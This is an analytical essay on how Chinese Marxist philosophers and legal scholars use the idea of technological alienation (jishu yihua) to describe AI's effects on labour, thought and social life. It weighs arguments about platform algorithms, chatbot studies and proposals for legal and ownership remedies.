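# Technological alienation (jishu yihua, 技术异化) as a Chinese account of AI risk

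## What does "technological alienation" mean, and where does the idea come from?

Technological alienation (*jishu yihua*, 技术异化) is a term that Chinese philosophers, Marxist theorists and legal scholars use for a reversal in which a technology people have made comes to dominate them as a foreign power. Many of them now apply the term to artificial intelligence. Some write *keji yihua* (科技异化), "alienation of science and technology", with much the same meaning. *Yihua* is the usual Chinese word for what Karl Marx called *Entfremdung*, alienation or estrangement. Its two characters mean roughly "turning into something other".

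When someone uses a phone to order lunch, look up a route or message a friend, each act leaves data behind. *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* (Wang Yaqi, 2026), which reads today's relations between humans and machines through Marx's account of machinery, describes how AI systems capture such data as people produce it and use it to predict what they will do, to the profit of the systems' owners. Users supply this raw material without noticing, and it comes back to them as a system that anticipates their behaviour. In Wang's view, the system is so responsive and so constantly available that people sink into it and cannot pull themselves out.

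### Marx's four aspects of alienated labour

The idea of alienation is older than Marx. For the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, alienation was a stage in which spirit externalises itself in the world, before it recognises that world as its own work. In 1841, Ludwig Feuerbach used the idea to criticise religion, arguing that human beings project their own qualities onto a god and then bow to it. Marx applied the idea to work in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. He began from what he took to be an economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce, and explained it by arguing that their product confronts them as "a power independent of the producer". He then derived four aspects of this condition, each from the ones before.

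First, workers are alienated from the product of their labor. They put their lives into an object that belongs to someone else, and the more they make, the larger the stock of capital that rules them. Marx compared this to religion, in which the more people put into God, the less they keep in themselves.

The second aspect is alienation from the activity of working. Marx argued that workers could not be estranged from their product unless they had already become estranged from themselves while making it, because the product only sums up the activity. Wage work belongs to someone else and is a means of meeting needs outside the work, so people feel at home only when they are not working. His evidence was that they avoid such work "like the plague" as soon as nothing compels them to do it.

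The third is alienation from species-being (*lei benzhi*, 类本质), Marx's term for what is distinctively human. Bees and beavers also build, he wrote, but they make only what they or their young immediately need. Humans can make things they don't immediately need, work to the standard of any species, and aim for beauty. This free and conscious activity distinguishes the species, and wage labour reduces it to a way of staying alive.

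The last form is alienation from other people. When people lose their common nature, they also lose what joined them, and each comes to judge the others from his or her own position as a worker.

Marx then asked whom the alien product belongs to. He rejected the gods and nature as answers and concluded that "only man himself can be this alien power over man". In his 1844 theory, the product is hostile to its maker because another person is its master, so a thing never dominates anyone by itself.

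### Objectification and alienation

Marx distinguished alienation from objectification, which happens in all labour when people put their abilities into something they make. A carpenter who builds a table for her own kitchen objectifies her skill and loses nothing by it. Objectification becomes loss and bondage only "under these economic conditions", as Marx put it, where the product belongs to someone else.

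Marx returned to the point in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58. As labour grows more productive, it leaves behind an ever larger stock of tools and materials, which he called objectified labour. Under capital, he wrote, the emphasis falls "not on the state of being objectified" but on being alienated, dispossessed and sold. He accused the economists of his day of confusing the two. They saw that modern production needs a huge stock of objectified labour and concluded that this stock must stand over the workers as someone else's property. Marx thought workers really were dominated by what they had produced, and that this was necessary for a certain period of history, but not a permanent requirement of production. Machines would remain "agencies of social production" if the associated workers owned them.

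This distinction makes the theory harder to apply to AI. A language model contains a great deal of human writing and skill, but for a Marxist this is objectification, which is not in itself a problem. To show alienation, a critic must also show that what people have put into the model gives someone power over them.

### The machine that employs the worker

Marx wrote little about machines in the 1844 manuscripts but much more in his later work. In *Capital Volume One*, he compared two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system. In the first, workers of many kinds skillfully tend a set of machines. In the second, the factory is a "vast automaton" and the workers are among its organs, all subordinate to a self-regulating force. Ure treated the two descriptions as equivalent, but Marx pointed out that people control the machinery in the first, while the machinery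 controls people in the second. He argued that the first description fits any large-scale use of machines and the second fits their use by capital.

Marx then described how this reversal happens in the factory. The skill of handling a tool passes from the worker into the machine. The factory worker has to follow the machine's motion instead of setting the motion of his own tools, as a craft worker does, and so "the machine makes use of him". Since the machine's motion doesn't depend on any particular worker, owners can change the personnel without stopping the work. Marx argued that the instruments of labour employ the worker in all capitalist production, because its purpose is to enlarge capital, and that in the factory this inversion acquires "technical and palpable reality".

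A passage in the *Grundrisse* comes closer to AI, because it concerns knowledge. Marx wrote that the science built into a machine is not in the worker's mind, but "acts upon him through the machine as an alien power". The skill and learning of the whole society, which he called the "social brain", thus appear as a property of capital. Even here, he did not equate the machine with its owner's power. He argued that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money, and that machinery makes workers dependent only because they encounter it as wage workers.

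Marx wrote that it took workers "both time and experience" to learn to distinguish machinery from its use by capital. *Capital* recounts two centuries of attacks on the ribbon loom, a machine that wove several ribbons at once. A mayor of Danzig was said to have had its inventor secretly killed, and the Senate of Hamburg had the loom burnt in public. The machine-breaking of the English Luddites followed in the early nineteenth century.

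Wang Yaqi applies this account to AI almost unchanged. In Wang's version, machinery is the material form of society's accumulated knowledge, or "general intellect" (一般智力). Capital takes control of that knowledge and rules workers through it, and AI continues the pattern. Wang admits that the properties of AI can't be derived from the machines of Marx's time, because those replaced muscle and had almost nothing to do with mental work. That overstates the gap a little, since the *Grundrisse* passage is about knowledge leaving the worker and entering the machine. A harder difference to account for, which Wang also mentions, is that AI systems learn and solve problems with some autonomy, and people fear that they will escape human control. Marx's automaton moved uniformly, and he could explain everything it did to workers by its owner's aims.

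### When the alien power is called "technology"

The claim that people make a thing and it comes to rule them can be made about either capital or technology, but much of Marx's reasoning no longer applies when technology replaces capital. Marx concluded that the master of the alien product is another human being, whereas a technology that dominates by itself needs no such person behind it. The people who suffer also change, from wage workers to anyone who uses technology, including the factory owner.

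Both versions appear in Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu's 2022 article *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神*, which proposes an ethical response to the alienation of science and technology. For the ages of steam and electricity, they keep Marx's view that private ownership was the root of the evil and technology itself was a progressive force. They revise this view for the present, arguing that capital and technology used to collude (合谋) but have now merged (合流). When the two only colluded, it seemed that a society could solve the problem by abolishing private ownership and keeping the machines. Now, on their account, technology can't be separated from capital, and it has lost its good side and taken on only the badness of capital. They support this claim by describing a data economy in which every internet user becomes raw material for a "data factory". This is weak support, because a society could change who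 owns and controls the data.

Wang Tianmin and Gao attribute alienation to rivalry between states and science's built-in drive towards novelty, as well as the pursuit of profit. They find mild forms of alienation before capitalism, citing the statement in the *Laozi*, the Daoist classic, that great falsehood came with cleverness. They trace the severe, modern form to a Western habit of setting humans against nature. They therefore propose an ethical remedy that combines limits on high-risk research, better moral training for scientists, and a return to the Confucian ideal of assisting heaven and earth in nourishing things.

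Even species-being means something different here. The workers in Marx's 1844 manuscripts lose their free activity because they have to sell it. Wang Tianmin and Gao fear that machines will come to match human knowledge, feeling and will, so that people can no longer tell what is special about being human. That loss could occur even in a world without wage labour.

### A contested word in China

Marx's readers have long debated whether he still held a theory of alienation in his later years. Kamenka (1962), in *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, observed that *Capital* does not rely on the word, but argued that the idea remains central under other names, such as the "fetishism of commodities", in which people let their own product dominate them. The question became political in China in the early 1980s.

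Wang Ruoshui, a deputy editor of the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, had once helped write criticism of Marxist humanism, the reading of Marx that puts human freedom at the centre. The Cultural Revolution and the cult of Mao changed his mind. From 1980 he published essays on alienation and humanism, arguing that alienation could occur under socialism too. Zhou Yang, who had overseen literature for the Party under Mao and was then imprisoned in the Cultural Revolution, took a similar position late in life. The 8964 Museum, a memorial site for the 1989 protests, records that some theorists in these years called for resistance to "power alienation". The phrase applies Marx's idea to political authority, which people create but which then has power over them.

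Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, rejected the argument in a speech to the Central Committee on 12 October 1983. In *The Party's Urgent Tasks On the Organizational and Ideological Fronts*, Deng (1983) maintained that after Marx discovered the law of surplus value, he used "alienation" only for wage labour in capitalist society. Deng complained that some comrades now found alienation in the economy, politics and ideology of socialism, and even explained China's reforms as a way of overcoming it. He thought this would lead people to "criticize, doubt and negate socialism", and he considered the confusion about humanism and alienation a very serious problem. The speech also warned against "mental pollution", more often translated as "spiritual pollution", and a campaign under that name followed. In December, the *People's Daily* carried an article on errors in the study of alienation.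 Wang Ruoshui lost his editorship in 1983, and the Party expelled him in 1987.

Deng's speech mixes two arguments, one about how Marx used the word "alienation" and one about whether the condition exists outside capitalism. The *Grundrisse* gives Deng some support on the first, since its passages on alienation concern labour under capital. But Marx's usage cannot settle the second. Even if he reserved the word for capitalism, the condition may also have arisen elsewhere, and in 1844 he had himself applied the word to religion, which is far older than wage labour.

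### Strict and loose uses of *yihua*

Writers in current Chinese journals use the word in two senses. In the strict sense, which is Marx's, people's own product or activity confronts them as a power that dominates them. Wang Yaqi uses the word this way, traces alienation to capitalist social relations, and concludes that Chinese socialism is opening a path beyond it.

In its loose use, "alienation" means only that something has degenerated or strayed from its purpose. Zhang Haiyan (2024), in *网络著作权算法私人执法的异化及其矫正*, examines the software online platforms use to enforce copyright by blocking users' uploads. Zhang warns that badly designed and poorly regulated enforcement may "alienate" into a tool for private interests. Users then lose income and room to express themselves, and the public loses fair use of protected works. Zhang proposes legal remedies, including reviews of algorithms and a right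 for users to an explanation and an appeal. This argument would hold whether or not users had made the power that restricts them, so "degenerate" could replace "alienate" throughout without weakening the case for reform.

Other texts fall between the two. Wang Tianmin and Gao cite Marx on capital and on how ingenious machines make workers stupid, but they define alienation as a thing's departure from its own nature, an idea they take partly from Martin Heidegger. By that definition, a technology can be alienated even if it doesn't dominate anyone.

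The term appears in several fields. Zhang's article was published in *Politics and Law*, a journal of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, which covers the philosophy of science and technology, published Wang Tianmin and Gao's article in a special section that followed the government's March 2022 guidelines on the ethics of science. Wang Yaqi's article, in the social-science journal of a provincial technical university, quotes Sun Weiping's 2020 article on AI and "new alienation" (*xin yihua*, 新异化) from *Social Sciences in China*, one of the country's most prominent journals. These four articles show how broadly the term is used, but they are too few to show how common it is. A keyword count would also be hard to interpret, because it would group Zhang's discussion of copyright filters with Sun's account of human beings as "slaves" of an intelligent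 society.

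## How is AI said to alienate people?

Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, gives a very broad answer in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022), first published in Chinese in 2020. Sun argues that as AI reshapes society, it "splits into its own opposites" and becomes a new alien force outside the people who made it. Intelligent technology becomes the basic technical support of the whole society and comes to dominate people, openly or covertly, until they are "vassals" and "slaves" of a fast-moving intelligent system. As AI takes over more and more work, the people Sun calls the "digital poor" lose the opportunities and value that work gave them, the world economy shuts them out, and their existence becomes "empty and absurd". Intelligent robots also blur the line between humans and machines, which unsettles the human position as a conscious agent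 and makes "What is man?" a pressing question again.

These steps describe rather different problems. Marx's factory workers suffered because they had to work for someone else, whereas the digital poor suffer because nobody wants their work. Marx's idea of species-being connects the two to some extent, since people who realise themselves through work lose something when it disappears. But Marx thought wage labour had already taken away most of this self-realisation, so a Marxist has to explain what the digital poor had left to lose. The blurring of humans and machines, which Wang Tianmin and Gao also fear, could happen without giving anyone power over anyone else.

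The claim about "vassals" also needs an explanation of how AI would come to rule people. Society depends on electricity too, but few people feel ruled by it. AI might differ because it can rank people, assign their tasks and make judgements for them. In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* (2022), Wang Shuixing rejects the view that AI alienates people and calls it a "new confirmation" of human nature. Other Chinese authors have looked for the mechanism in particular areas of life, especially work.

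### Labour

Xiao Feng, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, argues that digital technology, with AI at its core, has extended Marx's four aspects of alienated labour. *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* (Xiao Feng, 2022) matches four kinds of technology with four new kinds of alienated labour, each of which arises when capital takes over the technology.

| Technology | Resulting labour | Example |
|---|---|---|
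| Platforms | Emotional labour for sale (售卖性情感劳动) | A livestream host hides her real feelings and performs the mood that fans will pay for |
| Production systems | Forced labour that looks voluntary (主动性受迫劳动) | A programmer takes on longer hours to avoid losing the job |
| Communication | Unpaid labour through consumption (消费性免费劳动) | Someone watches videos on a phone, and the platform turns the viewing record into a product |
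| Surveillance | Transparent labour under constant watch (全景式透明劳动) | An employer tracks staff by live location and keeps messaging them after work |

Xiao Feng describes the livestream host's work as emotional labour, the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's expressions for pay. He argues that platform work separates workers from their feelings, as industrial work separated them from their physical labour. The fans are working too, because their replies and attention generate data for the platform's owner.

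Programmers are alienated in a less obvious way. Automated production turns workers from operators into supervisors, and Xiao Feng accepts that this gives them some real control over their work. But workers are employed only while their activity is useful to capital, so they push themselves to stay useful. They work extra hours that nobody orders but that they can't safely refuse.

Watching videos becomes labour only if the platform collects the viewing data and uses it in production, and if people watch for longer than it takes to cover the cost of making the programme. Since viewers receive little or nothing, Xiao Feng concludes that the rate of exploitation tends towards infinity.

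Xiao Feng draws most of his support from Marx and media theorists. On surveillance he also cites a 2020 American documentary about social media, and he reports, without giving figures, that heart disease and strokes are killing programmers young. The programmer is his most convincing case, because the threat of replacement explains how the system gains power over someone who seems free. The unpaid viewer is a less convincing case, because a platform may well exploit people by taking valuable data for nothing without gaining power over them. Xiao Feng points to targeted advertising and addictive design, which surely have power over some users, but hardly the same power over everyone who watches a video.

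AI may also both liberate and alienate labour. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, argue that AI makes it more feasible for people to direct their own work, and they see open-source communities as resisting capital's monopoly on knowledge. But they conclude that AI displaces living labour and produces new alienated labour, and that these communities can't break capital's control by themselves.

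Tian Silu (2022), a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, treats the problem as one that courts could decide. Labour law protects workers because they are subordinate to an employer. Lawyers usually look for personal subordination (the worker obeys orders), economic subordination (the worker depends on terms the employer sets) and organisational subordination (the work is part of the firm's operations). Couriers and drivers who choose their own hours can seem independent by these standards. In *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制*, Tian argues that many of them are under tighter control than before through technical subordination (技术从属性), his term for the employer's control of workers through the tools they use.

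On a platform, software exercises this control by repeatedly tracking a worker, issuing an instruction, rating the result, and using the rating to decide who gets the next order. It gives better orders to workers who follow the rules and fewer orders to those who don't. Because workers seem to be dealing with a program, the employer behind it can more easily avoid legal responsibility. Tian calls the employer's ability to direct people's conduct through such software "algorithmic power" (算法权力) and treats it as an extension of the ordinary right to manage.

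Tian's main test is whether technical control has gone so far that workers have lost their autonomy. A court would ask, for example, whether they can refuse the program's instructions, whether the system alone sets their conditions, and whether they must submit to its monitoring and appraisal. Tian wants courts to weigh these signs alongside the older ones. He cites two Beijing cases against the same company with nearly identical facts. The court found an employment relationship in the case where the worker had died, but not in the one where the injury was less serious. Tian objects that the severity of an injury has no bearing on whether the injured person was an employee.

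Tian uses the idea of alienation to explain why algorithmic power needs limits. An algorithm is a product of human labour, he writes, and must not become an alien technical force that rules workers. He would require employers to explain to workers or their union a system's aims, logic and likely effect on working conditions. Under his proposal, an algorithm could not cut someone's pay, discipline them or dismiss them on its own, because such decisions depend on circumstances that fixed rules leave out. Employers also couldn't use location data to stop workers from organising. Some of these limits have precedents. In January 2022, for example, Shanghai authorities told platforms not to assess workers by the "strictest algorithm" (最严算法).

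Tian accepts that algorithms could match people to jobs quickly and reduce a supervisor's personal bias, and he does not treat them as bad in themselves. His proposals rest mainly on statutes, cases and legal theory, but he also draws on fieldwork by the sociologist Chen Long. For *“数字控制”下的劳动秩序* (2020), Chen spent five and a half months working in a team of food-delivery riders in Beijing. He found that the company had passed direct control of the riders to its software and its customers, and that the riders then directed their anger at both. The software gathered data on the riders' work and used the results to organise it. Riders thus helped to manage themselves without realising it, and became less willing to resist.

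This comes close to alienation in the strict sense, since the riders' own activity becomes a power that directs them. Working as a rider let Chen see how the control operates. But he observed only one team in one city, so he couldn't show how common the experience is, and without a comparison group he couldn't tell whether riders under human dispatchers would have had more freedom.

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more concerned with how platform work feels. Workers her team interviewed repeatedly asked who would do such a job if not to survive. In *From Platform Economies to Platform Justice* (2021), she writes that none of them had real difficulty making ends meet, but almost all felt very poor. She calls this "poverty of meaning" (意义贫穷), a phrase she borrows from the anthropologist Xiang Biao. One highly rated cleaner, Mrs Li, sometimes drank nothing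 for eight hours because clients disliked her using the bathroom. A rider named Ma had owned a hair salon until her husband lost 1.5 million yuan gambling online. She parked her electric motorcycle a kilometre from home and took off her uniform so that the neighbours wouldn't laugh at her.

Sun Ping's essay gives no sample size and doesn't explain how the team chose its interviewees, so "almost all" is hard to interpret. AI's role in the stories is also uncertain. Ma was ashamed of a low-status job, and Sun Ping herself links much of the loss of meaning to stigma. Platforms put pressure on cleaners by building their systems around the client, but domestic workers had to please demanding employers long before apps existed.

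### Thought

Marx argued that factory machines took over the worker's skill, and the claim about thought applies the same reasoning to judgement. People maintain their judgement by comparing sources, noticing when an answer doesn't fit, and trying ideas that fail. If they ask an AI system instead, they get a conclusion without that practice. They reflect less, and have no view of their own to help them criticise the answer. They also become less creative, because they choose among the system's suggestions before coming up with any ideas themselves. As their judgement weakens, they have more reason to ask the system again, and eventually it guides them instead of serving as their tool.

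People alienated by AI would lose their subjectivity (*zhutixing*, 主体性), their standing as people who judge, choose and act. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue describe a related danger for values in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*. Developers try to align AI with human values, but Sun and Wang argue that values can also pass from AI to people. They call this "reverse value alignment" and divide it into stages of value deception, the surrender of sovereignty, and reverse colonisation. In *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026) argue that automation has moved from producing material wealth to producing meaning, and they think this breeds a "transparent nihilism" (透明的虚无主义).

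These arguments concern where a tendency leads. An experiment can test whether relying on AI weakens thinking in the first place. Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran one with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their usual books and notes. All the students then took an exam without help.

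During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with books and notes. In the exam they scored 17 percent lower, although they didn't think they had learned less. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

This is good evidence for part of the claim, because the plain chatbot left students less able to work alone and they didn't notice. But both chatbots ran on the same model, so the presence of AI alone can't explain the loss. It probably happened because students with the plain version let it do the work. The exam came soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show a lasting decline. The students were also still learning a skill, while the claim about alienation mostly concerns adults losing judgement they already have. A school mathematics exam also measures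 little of students' capacity for criticism or creativity.

### Social life

The simplest claim about social life is that contact through machines takes up time people would otherwise have spent together. *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* describes a life in which virtual contact spreads and face-to-face contact becomes marginal, alienating people from one another. *论数字资本主义时代的技术异化* also criticizes the shift to virtual contact, but attributes it to capital's control of technology. Xiao Feng adds that people online can escape ordinary moral constraints and play several roles at once, and he fears that the unified self they have offline will gradually fragment.

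Hu and Wang are concerned more with the quality of contact than with the time spent on it, so on their account people could meet every day and still be alienated. They argue that technologies of control produce an image of society that comes to have power over people's relations with each other. People watch one another constantly, and their relations have "pressure but no density" (有压力而无密度).

Sun Ping gives an example of a system coming between two people. A rideshare driver in China, short of money after an accident, took several orders at once and used a shortcut to finish them on time. The app's location alerts frightened his passenger, who jumped from the moving car. Sun Ping interprets this as a case where both people trusted the system instead of each other, so its guidance replaced first communication and then trust. That may be right, but a passenger alone with a silent stranger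 on an unfamiliar road might have panicked without any alert. The app also did not displace an existing relationship, since the two would probably never have met without it.

Research on AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company, tests displacement more directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry et al., 2025) reports a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day tended to finish the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and had less contact with others.

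Displacement would produce that pattern, but the participants chose how long to talk, so those who were already becoming isolated may have used the chatbot more because of their isolation. Every group also used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who went without one. A trial that randomly assigned some people to have no chatbot would give a clearer answer about time, though it would still need to measure what Hu and Wang call density.

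## Is the technology at fault, or the society that uses it?

Chinese authors disagree about why AI alienates people, much as a delivery rider who resents the app on her phone could blame either the software or the company that runs it. Some hold that AI itself turns into an alien force. Others hold that it does so only because private owners use it for profit, which Chinese Marxists call its capitalist application (资本主义应用). On the second view, a society could keep the technology and solve the problem by changing who controls it, whereas on the first, AI would alienate people in any society.

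### AI as an alien force

Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun argue that the problem began long before AI. Since industrialisation, they say, automation has spread from the labour process to whole companies and then to the world economy, and technology has directly shaped society and people's place in it at each stage. With AI, they see a structure emerging that runs without human intervention. *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* raises the more distant possibility that a self-aware superintelligence could make alienation worse.

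Sun Weiping's "new alienation" seems to belong here too, since he describes people as vassals of an intelligent system, but he also blames private ownership. In *论数字资本主义时代的消费异化* (2022), an article on consumption, he distinguishes a "logic of capital" from a "logic of technology". Capital has to grow, so consumers become a means of profit. Technology tends to maximise efficiency, so people and places with no practical use are passed over. Sun argues that private ownership lets these tendencies reinforce each other. Shopping platforms identify what people want and push products at them, easy credit lets them pay without hesitating, and the debt commits them to future work.

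Sun wants to abolish the logic of technology as well as private ownership, so he must think that technology does some harm of its own. His example is the digital networks that connect wealthy cities and districts and leave out the "digital poor". But the logic of capital already explains why a company would ignore poor districts where it can't make money, so the example can't show what harm technology adds.

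### The mode of production

Yuan Wei (2021), who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, begins *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* by arguing that AI can't rule anyone. In Yuan's view, humans engage in practice (实践), by which he means purposeful, creative and self-aware activity that changes both the world and the people doing it, while AI only carries out instructions or algorithms. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not know that it was playing Go. Yuan also ranks AI below animals in one respect, because it has no needs. He concludes that AI is an objectification of human powers, a "machine 2.0" that replaces some mental as well as physical labour.

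Yuan's claim that AI can't invent anything or find a new way of doing something is out of date, because AI systems now do both. A larger problem is that a machine can dominate people without understanding what it does. The factory machinery Marx described had no purposes of its own, but he still wrote that it made use of the worker. Yuan's argument shows at most that AI isn't a master in the way a person is.

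Yuan argues that AI's effects on people depend on who owns it and what the society values, and that the mode of production determines both. Under capitalism, in his account, owners use AI to replace workers who have nothing to sell but their labour. The rich may eventually combine AI with genetic engineering to turn themselves into a superior elite. Companies sell private data, and rival states build intelligent weapons, which Yuan considers the real basis for Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end humanity. Under socialism, he expects the same technology to shorten necessary work and give everyone free time.

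Unemployment fits this explanation well. A machine that takes over someone's job threatens her livelihood only if she depends on the wages, and a society could share the gains from the machine so that she doesn't. The explanation is less convincing for weapons. Yuan blames war on conflicts between capitalist states, but a socialist state with armed rivals would also have a reason to build intelligent weapons. Wang Tianmin and Gao allow for this by including rivalry between states among the causes of alienation.

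Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo defend the technology by arguing that it has no values of its own. They write that the efficiency of a steam engine doesn't depend on the factory system, and that the nature of deep learning doesn't depend on its developers' beliefs. That is true of the method, but people deal with particular systems, which somebody has trained to keep them watching or to shorten delivery times. Liu and Li themselves write that owners impose their aims on users through algorithms. A new owner could change those aims, but if a government took over a video platform tomorrow, the system would go on maximising viewing time until someone retrained it.

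### Wang Shuixing's answer to Sun

Wang Shuixing, a professor of Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University, responds to Sun by name. He lists "new alienation" among the doomsday theories of AI, alongside the singularity and the "useless class", and warns Chinese scholars against blindly following Western academic discourse. He accepts that attention to alienation can keep a society clear-headed about technology. But he considers any new alienation an interlude in historical progress, and he sees AI on the whole as a "new confirmation" (新确证) of the human essence.

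Marx meant several things by the human essence, and Wang argues that AI enriches each of them. One is labour, where AI takes over dull and exhausting work and leaves people the work that needs intuition, feeling and imagination. Another is social relations, which smartphones extend across the world. Wang also thinks that constant connection makes people truly a species, because what one person learns can quickly become common knowledge. More generally, he argues that all technology is human technology, so the human essence grows as technology grows, and neither has a final limit. He thinks even the risks contribute to this growth, since people develop their powers by overcoming them.

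The claim that every technology enlarges the human essence is too broad. It would apply even to software that tracks a rider all day, and no technology could count as alienating, whatever it did to people. Wang could also reach his conclusion without examining AI. The problem is worse when he discusses risk, because he treats harm as another opportunity for growth.

Wang could give a good reply, because his article separates the human essence from its realisation. On this reading, the essence is what humanity as a whole can do, and the social system determines whether particular people get to use and enjoy those powers. Dispatch software adds to what humanity can do, but when it is applied in a capitalist way, the company takes the gain and the rider has less control over her day. Alienation would then be the gap between what humanity can do and how its members live, which people can observe.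 This is close to Marx's starting point in 1844. It also fits Wang's earlier article, *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (2021), where he argued that AI will promote free and full human development only if people combine the technological revolution with a social one.

But this reply removes most of Wang's disagreement with Sun. Sun describes what happens to people who lose their work or their say in decisions, while Wang describes what the species gains, so they could both be right. Wang comes close to admitting this in his conclusion, where he writes that AI will both alienate and enrich people, but mainly enrich them. He offers no measure to show that the enrichment will be greater.

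The reply also assumes that the social system causes the harm, but some harm may have a more local cause. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, only the plain chatbot hurt students' exam results. The students with the hint-giving version lived under the same social system, so the tool's design probably explains the difference.

### Would socialism remove the alienation?

Most writers who blame the capitalist use of technology expect socialism to cure alienation. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, argues that AI gives people free time, wealth and a higher standing as subjects, but that private ownership turns these gains into unemployment, inequality and enslavement to things. Liu holds that only public ownership offers a way out. Li Mi (2021), in *人工智能的民生伦理审视*, contrasts the "evil" that AI does to people's livelihoods under capitalism with the "good" it can do under Chinese socialism.

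Liu and Li explain in more detail how China's system could resolve technological alienation. They expect its "people-centred" policy to widen education in AI and to stop opaque algorithms from controlling work. They also expect the "new nationwide system" (新型举国体制), under which the state concentrates resources on key technologies, to keep capital from monopolising AI. Their example is a project that sends data from eastern China to computing centres in the west over a network run by China Mobile, a state-owned company.

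That example concerns the control of cables and data centres, and it doesn't show that anyone's work became freer. Research on Chinese platforms is less encouraging, because software controls the Beijing riders Chen Long studied and the platform workers in Tian Silu's article in much the way that Liu and Li attribute to capitalism. Sun's article on consumption is about "digital capitalism", but its example of alienated contact is people at the same table messaging each other through WeChat and Weibo, which are both Chinese services.

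Xu Jingyi (2025) compares the two systems in *马克思机器体系理论视域下人工智能技术资本主义应用困境研究*, but the examples of exploited gig workers come from American firms. Only the top 4 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online tasks, earn more than $7.25 an hour. A contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and hateful text. Xu gives no comparable account of Chinese platform workers.

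Xu also treats robots differently in the United States and China. Xu links American automation to the loss of 1.3 million production jobs in manufacturing between 2007 and 2020. But Xu presents the 276,300 industrial robots installed in China in 2023, more than seven times the American number, as a sign of leadership. Xu does want the Chinese government to respond to technological unemployment by helping workers move between regions, and so recognises that robots could eliminate jobs there too.

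A defender of socialism could reply that private companies run most of China's delivery platforms, so the riders suffer from the capitalist application of technology inside a socialist country. This is a reasonable Marxist answer, but it means that a socialist government doesn't protect workers from alienation when they work for private companies. It can also become circular, because Yuan defines socialist production by its aim of serving the whole society, which would let him dismiss any harmful system as not truly socialist. A fairer test would compare similar platforms under private and public ownership to see whether public ownership gave workers more say over their pay, pace and monitoring.

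Yuan accepts that AI can cause harm under socialism, for instance when individuals in a dispute use it to attack each other. He thinks such risks are much smaller and fairly easy to remove. His example leaves out employers and officials, who have more power over other people than private individuals do.

Wang Shuixing concedes more, writing that people can fully realise their essence only under communism, so alienation will persist throughout the transition to it. He argues that AI alone will not end alienation, because people also have to change the system in which they use it. He is inconsistent about this, because he also extends Marx's remark that the hand mill gives society the feudal lord and the steam mill the industrial capitalist, adding that a "smart mill" will produce socialism and communism, as if the technology would be enough. The Chinese Communist Party regards China as on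 the way to communism, so Wang's concession implies that alienation can exist in China today. That is close to the view Deng condemned in 1983, although Wang speaks of a long historical period and doesn't accuse any Chinese institution.

### Ownership, law, education and culture

Xiao Feng wants the socialist application of digital technology to turn it back into a mere tool of labour, and *论数字资本主义时代的技术异化* calls for abolishing capitalist private ownership. Sun is more specific, proposing joint public ownership of data and digital technology, a central national database, individual shares in digital capital, and a tax on digital companies' data. The shares and the tax would pay people for what companies now take for free, but they wouldn't give anyone control over what a platform recommends. The national database would move power from companies to the state, and people would still need a way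 to challenge how the state used it.

Lawmakers can act without a change of ownership. Wen Ping (2026) proposes legal remedies in *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool"), which appeared in July in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. They include clear rules for data collection and algorithmic decisions, ethics review from research through to use, and liability for companies. Wen fears a society in which AI distributes information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can't understand or question it. People would then be treated as data points, and society as a giant testing ground for algorithms.

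Wen cites Marx's view that machines extend human abilities, but doesn't mention capitalism or private ownership. Wen instead blames an exaggerated faith in algorithms, data and computing power, and traces that faith to Western instrumental rationalism, the habit of judging things by their efficiency. Wen doesn't explain why Chinese companies would have the same habit. Most of the Marxist writers would point to profit. Because Wen leaves profit out, the proposed remedies don't require anyone to give up property, which makes them easier to adopt.

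Specific rules would probably help delivery riders soonest. Tian's proposal to stop algorithms from dismissing people on their own would limit the software's power no matter who owned the platform. Shanghai's instruction against the "strictest algorithm" shows that Chinese authorities are willing to intervene in how platforms manage people. An ethics review is less direct, because a company could pass one without giving its workers any right to appeal.

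Legal scholars can also misidentify the problem. Liu Yanhong (2019), a law professor at Southeast University, complains in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* that much Chinese research on AI and law uses the term "AI" loosely and invents problems to solve. Some of it treats theft through cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China has had cash machines since 1987. Other scholars want to punish robots, although robots feel no pain. She argues that AI has not challenged the basic doctrines of law, and that the real difficulty is applying them to new situations.

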